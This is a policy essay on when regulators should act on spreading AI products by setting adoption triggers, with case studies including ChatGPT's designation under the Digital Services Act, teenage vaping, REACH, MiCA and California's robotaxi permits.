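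The same applies to essential services. If 3 of a country's 100 payment companies use the same AI model, adoption is 3 per cent. But if those three handle 60 per cent of all payments, a failure of the model could stop most of the country's payments.

### Why accounts are not dependence

A person with an account may have used the product only once. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) reports that Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts an employee as active after a single deliberate action in 28 days. It also reports data from ActivTrak, a company that monitors office work, showing that 57 per cent of employees who used AI spent less than 1 per cent of their working hours in AI tools, which is under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. In a study of more than 120,000 workers, 82 per cent of AI users were still using it a quarter later, but only about 2 per cent had made it a consistent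 part of their work.

These figures are rough because Young is a consultant proposing his own way of measuring adoption, ActivTrak sells monitoring software, and time spent in AI tools may leave out AI built into other programs. Still, the gap between using AI and relying on it is large enough to matter. If 20 per cent of a workforce were active users and 2 per cent of those users relied on the product, only 0.4 per cent of the workforce would have trouble without it. A trigger set at 20 per cent active use would then raise a false alarm about dependence.

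Companies often have better measures for their own purposes. Microsoft classes people as habitual users of Copilot if they have used it in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. Slack's founder said that 93 per cent of teams that had exchanged 2,000 messages were still using the workplace messaging service. An authority could ask the maker of a companion chatbot which figure it uses to predict that a customer will stay, and how many customers have reached it. It could also count the people who talk to the chatbot for over an hour a day for three months. These are the people to study first, although heavy use doesn't prove harm.

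An outage is a good test of whether an organisation depends on an AI system. If a hospital has to cancel appointments when the system fails for an afternoon, it depends on the system, however few staff have accounts. The hospital probably doesn't depend on the system if nobody complains about the outage.

Counting accounts also misses people who use AI through another company's product. Suppose a firm sells scheduling software to 300 hospitals and rents the AI inside it from a developer. The developer may list the firm as a single customer, and the hospitals may not know whose model they use. A count of the developer's registered business users could miss all 300 hospitals.

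The law can leave the same gap. Firms that only build on other companies' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A companion app with 10 million users, built only on another company's model, would therefore have no obligations under the act.

Use is even harder to measure for models that anyone can download. Bommasani and colleagues note that the developers of these models may not know how people use them. The number of downloads is a poor substitute, because one copy might serve a million people while a thousand others sit unused. For essential services, regulators would do better to ask the organisations that buy AI which models they rely on, including models inside other products.

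### What the adoption figures of 2026 measure

Statistics on AI adoption can show that use is rising, but they are rarely good enough to determine when regulators should act. American surveys disagree widely, partly because some count firms and others count workers. If 99 firms had 10 employees each, one had 1,000, and only the large firm adopted AI, then 1 per cent of firms would have adopted it, but about half of all employees would work for an adopter.

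Measured adoption also depends on how the question is worded, as the jump in the US Census Bureau's figure showed, and on which firms are counted. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms used AI in 2025, and 55 per cent of large ones. It surveys only firms with at least 10 employees, while the American survey includes smaller employers, so the two overall figures are not directly comparable.

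Official surveys use careful samples but don't track individual products, so a health ministry can't use them to find out how many hospitals use a particular model. AI developers have much more detailed records but choose what to publish. The most informative example is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The study classified 1.9 per cent of messages as about relationships and personal reflection.

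Neither the 1.9 per cent share nor the total it implies, about 340 million messages a week, shows how many people are emotionally dependent. People could quote the share to dismiss concern about dependence or the total to raise it. The messages might come from many users who each asked for advice once, or from far fewer who wrote all day. The study also left out users who had given their age as under 18, so regulators cannot use it to answer questions about teenagers.

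Anthropic's *Economic Index* reports have a similar limit. They sort conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, by the kind of work involved. This helps show which tasks people hand over to AI, but the reports give percentages of conversations instead of numbers of people.

A regulator that wants to use a trigger will usually have to require companies to report usage figures. It should specify the product, the group, the period and the amount of use that counts, and ask every company the same question. It can then check the answers against the official surveys. If companies' totals imply that half of all small firms use AI and the national survey finds 15 per cent, at least one of those figures is wrong.

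### How companies game a count

Companies usually count their own users, and they have a reason to prefer a low number when a high one brings legal duties. The EU's Digital Services Act has the longest record of disputes over these counts. It imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and makes platforms publish their own figures.

The German fashion retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 30 million counted. It sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the second part of the business is a platform under the Act. Zalando estimated the lower figure from the other sellers' share of sales. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the European Commission could count all the users, because Zalando could not identify which of them had seen other sellers' offers.

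This rule makes sense for AI products too. If the maker of a general assistant can't separate people who use it for companionship from those who use it for spreadsheets, the authority can count all users until the maker produces better records. That count may overstate the risk for a while, so it is safer to use it to justify scrutiny than restriction.

In early 2024 the messaging service Telegram reported 41 million EU users, just under the threshold, and the Commission began checking the figure. Some services will be close to a threshold by chance, so being close is not evidence of cheating. To tell whether a service has underreported its users, an authority needs an independent estimate, for example from app stores, network traffic or a survey.

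Checking is harder when companies also decide for themselves whether a law applies to them. New York City requires employers to publish audits of certain automated hiring tools, but lets each employer judge whether its tool is covered. Wright and colleagues (2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Outsiders could not tell whether the others were breaking the law or had no such tool. Bommasani and colleagues use this experience to argue for using quantities that outsiders can verify.

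A company can also divide a product into parts that are each below the threshold. Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version had enough users to fall under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission treated Safari as one service. The Act expressly forbids splitting a service to avoid its thresholds. An AI rule should do the same, and should add together the users of apps that run on the same model, serve the same purpose and belong to the same group of companies.

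The authority's own counting method must also withstand a legal challenge. The Commission charges large platforms a supervisory fee based partly on their user numbers. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had set out its user-counting method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected the error. A government that plans to count AI users should set out its method in the law, or in rules the law clearly authorises, before it needs the number.

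Finally, companies may bunch just below a threshold. Many French labour rules apply from 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen's *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. Some had probably stayed small on purpose. But Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, in a 2010 study for France's statistical office, found much less bunching in payroll records than in tax declarations, which suggests that many firms had reported fewer employees than they had.

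Makers of AI products are unlikely to turn away many customers just to avoid filling in a form, since growth is worth far more to them. They have a stronger reason to limit growth or under-report it if crossing a threshold means a ban or an expensive audit. An authority can weaken that incentive by increasing duties in small steps and by keeping the power to investigate products below the threshold, much as the EU can designate an AI model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the set level.

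## Set the number by working back from the point of no return

An authority needs to set its trigger, the adoption level at which it starts to act, below the point of no return, because the product keeps spreading while officials write the rule. How far below depends on how fast the product is spreading and on the lead time, which runs from the day adoption crosses the trigger to the day the resulting rule or remedy becomes binding.

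### Estimating the point of no return

To find the point of no return, an authority has to estimate how expensive and disruptive reversal would be at different levels of adoption, and how much expense and disruption society would accept.

In the earlier example of 1,000 clinics, going back costs £10,000 per clinic at 5 per cent adoption and £50,000 at 60 per cent. If the cost per clinic rises steadily in between, it is about £28,000 at 30 per cent, or about £8.5 million for all 300 clinics. If the health service is willing to spend at most £8.5 million, its point of no return is 30 per cent adoption.

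Officials will rarely know the budget that precisely. If it could be anything from £5 million to £15 million, the point of no return is somewhere between 22 and 41 per cent. The uncertainty about adoption is less than twofold, even though the uncertainty about the budget is threefold, because the total cost rises faster than adoption does.

### The calculation

The following calculation is illustrative. It assumes that adoption follows a logistic curve, which real products often don't.

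Let s be the share of eventual users who have already adopted the product. Under logistic growth,

ds/dt = r × s × (1 − s)

This is easier to use in terms of odds, s/(1 − s), the ratio of people who have adopted to people who have yet to. At 20 per cent adoption, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The share speeds up and then slows down, but the odds grow at the constant rate r throughout, so they multiply by e^(rL) over a lead time of L years. For adoption to reach the point of no return only when the lead time ends,

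odds at the trigger = odds at the point of no return × e^(−rL)

To turn odds back into a share, divide them by one plus the odds.

Suppose the point of no return is 30 per cent adoption and the lead time is two years. The odds at 30 per cent are 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. If the odds double every six months, they double four times in two years, so the odds at the trigger are 0.429/16, or 0.027, which is about 2.6 per cent adoption. If the odds double only once a year, the odds at the trigger are 0.429/4, or 0.107, which is about 9.7 per cent adoption. For a product spreading as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa, the trigger is about 5.5 per cent.

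An official can estimate the growth rate from two counts. If adoption rose from 1 to 2 per cent in six months, the odds rose from 0.0101 to 0.0204, so they doubled in about that time.

The trigger also depends on how many clinics will eventually adopt the system. If only 60 per cent ever will, 30 per cent of all clinics is already half of the eventual users, and the trigger in the faster case rises from 2.6 to 3.5 per cent of all clinics. A regulator who wrongly assumes that every clinic will adopt would therefore set the trigger too low.

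### Planning for uncertainty

The table changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None (point of no return 30%, lead time two years, odds doubling every six months) | 2.6% |
| Point of no return 20% | 1.5% |
| Point of no return 40% | 4.0% |
| Lead time one year | 9.7% |
| Lead time three years | 0.7% |
| Odds doubling every four months | 0.7% |
| Odds doubling every year | 9.7% |

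Lead time and growth matter most, because each extra doubling of adoption within the lead time roughly halves the trigger. An authority will usually learn more by timing its own past procedures than by arguing about whether the point of no return is 25 or 35 per cent.

The authority should still plan on the low end of the range. Suppose the point of no return might be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent, and the authority plans on 30. If the point is actually 20, its rule will take effect about five months too late, and the harm done in those months will outlast the product. Planning on 20 would have meant starting five months earlier. If the point then turned out to be 40, the rule would be ready about eight months before the deadline, and the authority could postpone it.

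Mistakes about growth are larger but equally lopsided. An authority that expects the odds to double once a year will set the trigger at 9.7 per cent. If they double every six months instead, adoption will be 63 per cent when the rule binds. An authority that expects the faster growth will set the trigger at 2.6 per cent, and if the odds double only once a year, the rule will be ready at 9.7 per cent adoption, two years early.

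If regulators assume the worst about every input, the trigger will be too low to be useful. With a point of no return of 20 per cent, a lead time of three years and adoption odds that double every four months, the trigger is 0.05 per cent, which almost any product on sale will pass. It is more practical to use the low end of the range for the point of no return, the fastest growth that recent counts support, and the lead time that the authority has achieved in similar cases.

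### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act lets us test the calculation on a real product. Its threshold of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, applies to search engines as well as platforms. Once the European Commission designates a service, the provider must assess and reduce the risks the service poses to society, undergo yearly audits and give data to approved researchers.

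In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the previous six months (Jahangir (2025), *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*). The Commission said on 22 October that it had begun an assessment (Euronews (2025)). It designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, by which time the reported figure was 159.1 million. OpenAI has four months to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*), so the duties will apply from around the turn of 2027. That is 15 months after the end of the half-year in which the reported average first exceeded the threshold.

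Forty-five million users is a measure of reach, and nobody has shown that it is a point of no return. But the same arithmetic can show how early the process would have had to start for the duties to bind by the time the service reached 45 million. Use grew by a factor of 1.32 between the half-years ending in September 2025 and March 2026. At that rate, use roughly doubles in 15 months, or two and a half half-years (1.32^2.5 ≈ 2), so the process would have had to start at about 22 million users.

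That growth rate comes from a period when ChatGPT search was already far above the threshold. It had grown much faster before then. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the two earliest figures, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Growth since the previous figure | Trigger needed at that growth |
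|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | – | – |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 269% in five months | 0.9 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 192% | 3.1 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 32% | 22 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 17% | 31 million |

These calculations assume a constant percentage growth rate, which is close to logistic growth while a product is far below its ceiling. Assuming logistic growth with a ceiling of 450 million people, roughly the population of the EU, would lower the 22 million figure to about 18 million.

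The trigger should have been based on the rate at which the service approached 45 million, which would have put it at about 3 million or lower. But OpenAI's first published figure was already 11.2 million, so with a lead time of 15 months, no trigger based on published figures could have worked.

The half-yearly average also understated current use, because in a fast-growing service the latest month is well above the average of the last six. If use grew steadily at the rate of spring and summer 2025, an average of 41.3 million for the half-year to March 2025 implies about 60 million users in March. ChatGPT search had therefore probably passed the 45 million threshold while its published figure was still below it.

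### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

Designation can take much less than ten months. The Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023, about ten weeks after the user numbers it relied on were due, on 17 February (Lacourt, 2023, *DSA*). *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025) records that Amazon received preliminary findings five days after it published its figure. ChatGPT took longer at least partly because lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered it, whereas Amazon was plainly an online platform.

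The Act entered into force in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. It regulates intermediaries, which transmit or store information for other people, but a chatbot writes its own answers. The law professor Joan Barata told Jahangir that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the Act's main categories, and that only some of its features counted as search in the strict sense.

Under the Act, a search engine must let people search the whole web, at least in principle, but it can present the results in any format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT clearly meets this definition when it searches the web. The definition is harder to apply when ChatGPT answers from its training alone, because the Act counts only users who see "indexed" information. Lorente and Gardhouse would still count all ChatGPT users, since the software determines when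 to search and runs a search for about 46 per cent of queries. OpenAI counts only users of the search feature.

Lorente and Gardhouse also see ChatGPT as partly a platform, because customers can publish their own versions of it for others to use. That label would have raised another problem, because platforms are protected from liability for content their users upload, and calling a chatbot a platform would imply that its answers come from somebody else (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*).

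The Commission had hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stieffatre in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. It eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, which leaves some doubt about whether the new duties cover ordinary conversation. In Stan's example, they should cover a request for the names of local election candidates, but may not cover a discussion of whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, reply that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which arguably include the chat function. If they are wrong, the duties may miss the part of the product most likely to make people emotionally dependent.

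### E-cigarettes and American teenagers

American health agencies had annual figures on teenage vaping from early on but were slow to restrict it. The table shows the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days. The figures come from Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues (2018), in *Notes from the Field*, and from *Comparison of e-cigarette use prevalence and frequency by smoking status among youth*, which use the same national survey.

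| Year | Students using e-cigarettes | Action by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | – |
| 2014 | 13.4% | Proposed in April to extend its tobacco powers to e-cigarettes |
| 2015 | 16.0% | – |
| 2016 | 11.3% | Issued the final rule in May, in force from August |
| 2017 | 11.7% | Postponed the deadline for makers to apply for authorisation |
| 2018 | 20.8% | Sent over 1,300 warning letters and fines to shops that sold to minors |
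| 2019 | 27.5% | – |

Suppose, for illustration, that the FDA had wanted its rule in force before 20 per cent of students were vaping. Between 2011 and 2014 the odds of use grew about tenfold, doubling roughly every eleven months, and the rule took 28 months from proposal to effect. At that rate, the FDA would have had to propose the rule when about 4 per cent of students were vaping, a level probably passed in 2012 or 2013. It proposed the rule when use was already above 13 per cent.

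The rule did little when it first took effect, because makers could keep selling existing products until they had to apply for authorisation. The original deadline was November 2018. In July 2017 the FDA moved it to August 2022, according to CSP Daily News (2018). Health groups sued, and a court ordered the FDA to require applications by May 2020, later extended to 9 September 2020 (*E-CIGARETTES* (2021)). Measured to that date, the lead time was almost six and a half years, and the trigger would have had to be about 0.2 per cent, which is below the first figure in the table, 1.5 per cent.

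Teenage vaping did not follow a logistic curve either. It fell by almost a third in 2016 and then rose again, so a regulator who saw only the fall could reasonably have concluded that the fashion had passed. Cullen and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a new kind of e-cigarette, such as JUUL, that looked like a USB stick and contained a lot of nicotine. Regulators should therefore calculate growth separately for a new type of product, even if it belongs to a familiar category.

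The surveys also recorded how often students vaped, which indicates dependence better than whether they vaped at all. In 2017, 20 per cent of users vaped on at least 20 days a month, and in 2018 almost 28 per cent did. The share of all students who vaped this often rose from about 2.3 to 5.8 per cent in a year, a faster rise than in overall use.

Jamal, Park-Lee and Birdsey report in *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* that 7.8 per cent of high-school students were vaping in 2024. So the 27.5 per cent reached in 2019 was not a point of no return for schools, though it may have been for some of the students. Those students would normally have left high school by 2024, so a survey of schools that year can't show whether they quit. It also can't show how much of the fall was due to the FDA.

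Acting at 4 per cent would have had drawbacks. Cullen and colleagues accept that adult smokers may benefit from switching completely to e-cigarettes. When the final rule appeared, a financial analyst quoted in Convenience Store News' *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Deeming Regulation* warned that the rule could discourage smokers from switching and so damage public health. Her employer, Wells Fargo Securities, served investors, but her point is fair. An early ban to protect teenagers could have harmed adults, but early checks on shops that sold to minors would have been much less likely to harm them.

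### Most products that reach 3 per cent never reach 30

The main objection to a low trigger is that it will usually be a false alarm. The calculation assumes a product will keep growing, but most products stall. The growth rates people remember come from successes such as hybrid corn and ChatGPT.

Suppose 100 AI products reach 3 per cent adoption. Ten go on to reach 30 per cent, and five of those do serious, hard-to-undo harm costing £200 million each. A 3 per cent trigger catches all five but also raises 95 false alarms.

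Suppose scrutiny costs £500,000 per product and gives the authority enough warning to prevent half of the harm. Restriction prevents all of the harm but costs the public £20 million in lost benefits for each harmless product.

| | Scrutinise all 100 | Restrict all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | £500 million | £1,000 million |
| Cost | £50 million | £1,900 million |
| Net result | £450 million gained | £900 million lost |

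Restriction would be worthwhile at 3 per cent only if it cost less than about £10.5 million per harmless product. Scrutiny would pay for itself even if only one of the 100 products were harmful. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When 19 out of 20 alarms are false, the cost of acting on each false alarm has to be less than a nineteenth of the harm prevented by acting on each correct one. An early trigger is therefore defensible only for inexpensive measures.

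Even scrutiny can be too expensive for companies. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of the Digital Services Act's cost to a single large platform that range from $150 million (the research arm of a technology industry group) to €260 million a year (the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation). Few services with 3 million users could afford that, so the Commission couldn't sensibly have applied the full duties at the lower trigger that the ChatGPT calculation suggests. It could have applied a much cheaper duty at that level, such as reporting monthly user figures and briefly describing the main risks.

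An authority can also reduce false alarms by requiring fast growth as well as a minimum level of adoption. Suppose 30 of the 90 products that will stall have doubled their use in the past year, as have nine of the ten that will succeed. A trigger that requires both 3 per cent adoption and a doubling would then catch 39 products instead of 100, and the share that go on to reach 30 per cent would rise from 10 to 23 per cent. But the authority would miss one success. E-cigarettes would have stopped meeting a growth test in 2016, just before their use rose sharply again, so the authority should keep counting products that fail the test.

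False alarms do less damage if the duties they trigger end automatically. The European Commission cancels a designation under the Digital Services Act if the service stays below 45 million users for a full year. It ended the designation of the pornography site Stripchat in May 2025, and the extra duties stopped four months later, according to PPC Land (2026).

### Shortening the lead time

An authority that wants fewer false alarms can work faster instead of starting earlier. With a point of no return of 30 per cent and odds that double every six months, the trigger depends on the lead time as follows:

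| Lead time | Trigger |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.6% |
| 12 months | 9.7% |
| 6 months | 17.6% |
| 3 months | 23.3% |

An authority that can act in six months rather than two years can wait until adoption is nearly seven times as high. By then, many of the products that were going to stall will have stalled, and officials will have seen far more people use the rest.

If the Commission had designated ChatGPT as quickly as it did the first 19 services, the duties would have applied from about May 2026, with a lead time of seven months instead of 15. At the growth rate of spring and summer 2025, the trigger would have risen from 3.1 million to about 13 million, just above OpenAI's first published figure. A trigger based on published figures could therefore have worked.

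An authority can save the most time by doing work before a product reaches the trigger. In the ChatGPT case, the biggest saving would have come from deciding the legal category early. The question was already foreseeable in 2023, when a paper by Vermeulen and Lemoine set out ways to designate ChatGPT. The Commission could have published its own view then and heard OpenAI's objections before anything urgent depended on them.

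Counting users more often would save time too. With monthly figures, regulators would have known months earlier that ChatGPT search had passed 45 million. An authority can also draft the rule and consult on it in advance, leaving only the decision to bring it into force. In competition cases, interim measures can shorten the wait, as they did when Italy responded to the WhatsApp ban in ten weeks.

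One risk of preparing early is that a rule written for current products may not fit later ones. The categories of the Digital Services Act went out of date almost immediately. A rule that describes what a product does for its users, such as answering questions or keeping them company, should last longer than one that describes how it works.

Some of the lead time also protects people. Companies need time to comply and a chance to challenge the evidence, and courts may overturn a decision that skipped these steps. The four months the Digital Services Act allows for compliance are probably a better use of time than the ten months spent deciding whether ChatGPT was a search engine.

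A company may not change its behaviour as soon as a legal duty takes effect. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land. If an authority expects a company to comply only after a fine, it should add that time to the lead time. This may push the trigger below the lowest level of adoption the authority can measure.

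When that happens, or when the product has already passed the trigger, setting a number isn't enough. The authority then has to work faster or slow the product's growth with a cap that rises as evidence comes in. Halving the growth rate of the odds has the same effect on the trigger as halving the lead time. But a cap restricts the product, so it needs much stronger evidence than a request for user figures does.

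## Match the strength of the response to the level of adoption

An authority can set several adoption thresholds for one product and attach a stronger measure to each successive one, from a request for user figures to a cap. It asks for little at low adoption, because most products will stall, and adds duties only for those that keep growing.

| Measure | Cost if the alarm is false | What it teaches | Who has to prove what |
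|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and incident reports | Some staff time | How many people use the product and what goes wrong | The authority needs only a plausible account of the harm |
| Data access and testing | The price of the tests | Whether the harm is real and who suffers it | The maker supplies the evidence |
| Duties that keep exit possible | Engineering work, or running two services side by side | Whether users leave when they can | The authority shows that leaving is getting harder |
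| Cap on scale or growth | The benefits lost above the cap | What happens at one scale before the next | The authority justifies the cap, and the maker justifies raising it |
| Suspension | All the product's benefits, and perhaps the company | Whether people can manage without it | The authority shows urgent danger, and the maker then shows a repair |

Suppose 100 products reach the trigger for registration. Of these, 40 later reach the trigger for testing, ten reach the trigger for exit duties and three reach the trigger for a cap. If the four measures cost £20,000, £500,000, £5 million and £20 million per product respectively, the total is £132 million. Applying all four to all 100 products from the start would cost about £2.6 billion.

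The authority should skip steps when early reports show serious danger. It may also have to start drafting exit duties sooner than the table suggests, since they take longer to write than a suspension under an existing power.

Exit duties include portability (letting users take their data to a rival), interoperability (making rival services work together) and keeping a human alternative open. Sweden has a duty like the last one for cash. Banks closed their cash services as Swedes switched to cards and phones, so since 2021 the law has required the largest banks to keep a place to withdraw cash within 25 kilometres of almost everyone. But shops may still refuse cash, so people can struggle to spend what they withdraw. A hospital that keeps doctors who can read scans without AI would have a similar problem if its computer system accepted only AI reports.

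### More data as volume grows

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, has tied safety data to volume since 2007. According to reachonline.eu's *Title II*, which reproduces the law, the bands apply to each manufacturer or importer separately:

| Tonnes a year | What the company must submit |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic properties and short toxicity tests |
| 10 | Further toxicity tests and a chemical safety report |
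| 100 | Proposals for longer studies, including effects on unborn animals |
| 1,000 | Proposals for the longest and most expensive studies |

A company in a higher band must also provide the data required for the lower bands, according to HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator. A company that reaches the next band must tell the European Chemicals Agency immediately.

Tenfold steps give an authority some time between bands. If use of an AI product doubled every six months, it would take about 20 months to grow tenfold. An authority that copied REACH would need to check that the tests for one band could be finished in that time. Otherwise, the product would reach the next band before the results were in.

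Volume is a poor guide to danger, and REACH partly corrects for this. Its first registration deadline, in 2010, covered substances made or imported in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes. According to the Cyprus Ministry of Labour's *What applies after 31.5.2018*, it also covered known carcinogens from 1 tonne. An AI authority could similarly set lower adoption thresholds for products aimed at children.

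REACH produced a lot of data of uneven quality. By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. But two German federal agencies checked files on high-volume chemicals and found that about a third lacked required information. The EU then raised the share of files that the Chemicals Agency must check from 5 to 20 per cent. An authority that demands safety data from AI companies should expect similar gaps and budget for checking the data.

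Companies can also avoid a band's requirements by staying below its threshold. Ten importers who each bring in 0.9 tonnes of a chemical don't have to register it, although together they import 9 tonnes. According to the consultancy APA Engineering, a company must prove its volumes if it claims to have dropped to a lower band after the agency has drafted a demand for more data. This closes one loophole, but only for companies that have already registered.

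### A stop on new tokens

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), known as MiCA, goes further by requiring some companies to stop expanding. It covers crypto-assets, including tokens that aim to hold a stable value by tracking currencies or other assets. The EU worried that people might pay with these tokens instead of euros, which would weaken central banks' control over money.

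Under MiCA, an issuer must start reporting on its token's use once the token is worth more than €100 million, and supervisors can demand reports on smaller tokens. Under Article 23, the issuer must stop issuing the token when payments within one currency area average more than 1 million transactions and €200 million a day over a quarter. It then has 40 working days to submit a plan for bringing use back down. The same limit applies to electronic money in foreign currencies, such as tokens denominated in dollars.

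On a literal reading, the cap applies only if payments exceed both figures. A token used for 5 million €10 purchases a day would account for only €50 million and escape the cap, though it would be part of daily life for millions of people. Owners can also keep spending existing tokens after the cap applies, so any fall in use depends on the issuer's plan. Supervisors can require changes to that plan, such as a minimum denomination, to make sure use falls soon enough.

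Measurement is difficult too, because MiCA counts only payments, which excludes most trading. The technical standard for estimating payments in foreign-currency tokens applied from March 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. That was about nine months after the rules on issuers took effect. No issuer is publicly known to have reached the cap. The cap may have discouraged some issuers from promoting payments, but low demand for payments is a likelier explanation, since people mostly use these tokens to trade other crypto-assets.

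### A cap that counts the wrong cars

American law directly limits how many vehicles a company can sell under a safety exemption. A company can apply to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption if its vehicles don't meet a federal safety standard, for example because they have no brake pedal. According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026), the usual exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The company has to show that its vehicles are at least as safe overall as ones that comply.

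Slow reviews, rather than the 2,500-vehicle cap, have usually held companies back. General Motors applied for an exemption in 2018 and withdrew in 2020, then applied again in 2022 and withdrew in 2024, according to Claims Journal's *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (2025). Ford applied in 2021 and withdrew in 2023. Neither company found out whether 2,500 vehicles would have been enough. In June 2025 NHTSA quoted an admission that the process had been "rightly criticized for taking years".

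In July 2026 Zoox, a robotaxi company, received permission to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles commercially each year for two years (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The cap could limit Zoox's deployment if demand is strong.

The cap also does not address most of the risk. Self-driving cars with ordinary controls need no exemption, so Waymo could build a fleet of several thousand robotaxis with steering wheels without asking NHTSA. The danger of a driverless car comes mainly from its software. Yet in the Zoox decision, NHTSA said it had no authority to require safer driving software as a condition of an exemption, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

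Tesla found another way around the cap by certifying that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, already meets every standard and so needs no exemption (Axios, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, 2026). If that is correct, Tesla can make as many as it likes. NHTSA opened an investigation into the certification in September 2026, after Tesla put the cars into service in Austin.

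### Licences in stages

California regulates autonomous driving in stages, letting companies expand as they gain experience. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to carry paying passengers. Rules adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars. They also require a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)).

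Regulators can also expand a licence area by area. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first gave Waymo and its competitor Cruise commercial permits in September 2021. In November 2025 it extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

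Regulators can also move a company back to a more restricted stage. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Two months later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, after one of the cars hit and dragged a pedestrian and the DMV concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in 2024. The 2026 rules let the DMV order limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, which gives it more options between requesting a smaller fleet and suspending a permit.

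The California DMV restricted Waymo more narrowly. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. It reported more than a dozen such incidents to federal regulators in June and began returning to freeways in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

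The DMV acted in only six days because Waymo already had a permit that the agency could change. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incidents, and that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective repairs. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. The company also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no power, but continued freeway tests with specialists at the wheel, in effect returning to an earlier stage.

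This restriction could still lead to deaths if the warning behind it was a false alarm. Waymo claims that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so some passengers may now be travelling in more dangerous cars. But that figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, not freeways alone, and an average is weak evidence of the risk to workers in construction zones. Nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident, so the DMV seems to have acted on a warning before anyone was seriously injured.

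California has also changed the data it collects on self-driving cars. Its old reports focused on how often self-driving mode ended during tests, which was little help in judging cars already carrying paying passengers. The new reports cover miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. It is too early to tell whether companies will report these consistently.

### Libra: acting before anyone had used it

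In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency backed by a reserve of ordinary currencies and run by an association of companies in Geneva. It planned to launch in 2020 and offer Libra through Messenger and WhatsApp. Facebook had about 2.4 billion monthly users, so Libra could have reached hundreds of millions of people before a government finished writing a rule. A trigger based on Libra's own users would have come too late, so the more useful measure was how many people Facebook could offer it to.

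Authorities intervened before Libra launched. Leading Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Facebook to stop work on the project. Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that Libra could not proceed until Facebook addressed concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability. In October, a G7 working group took the same position on any currency of this kind with global reach. That month, two senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that joining Libra would bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business, and all three left within days.

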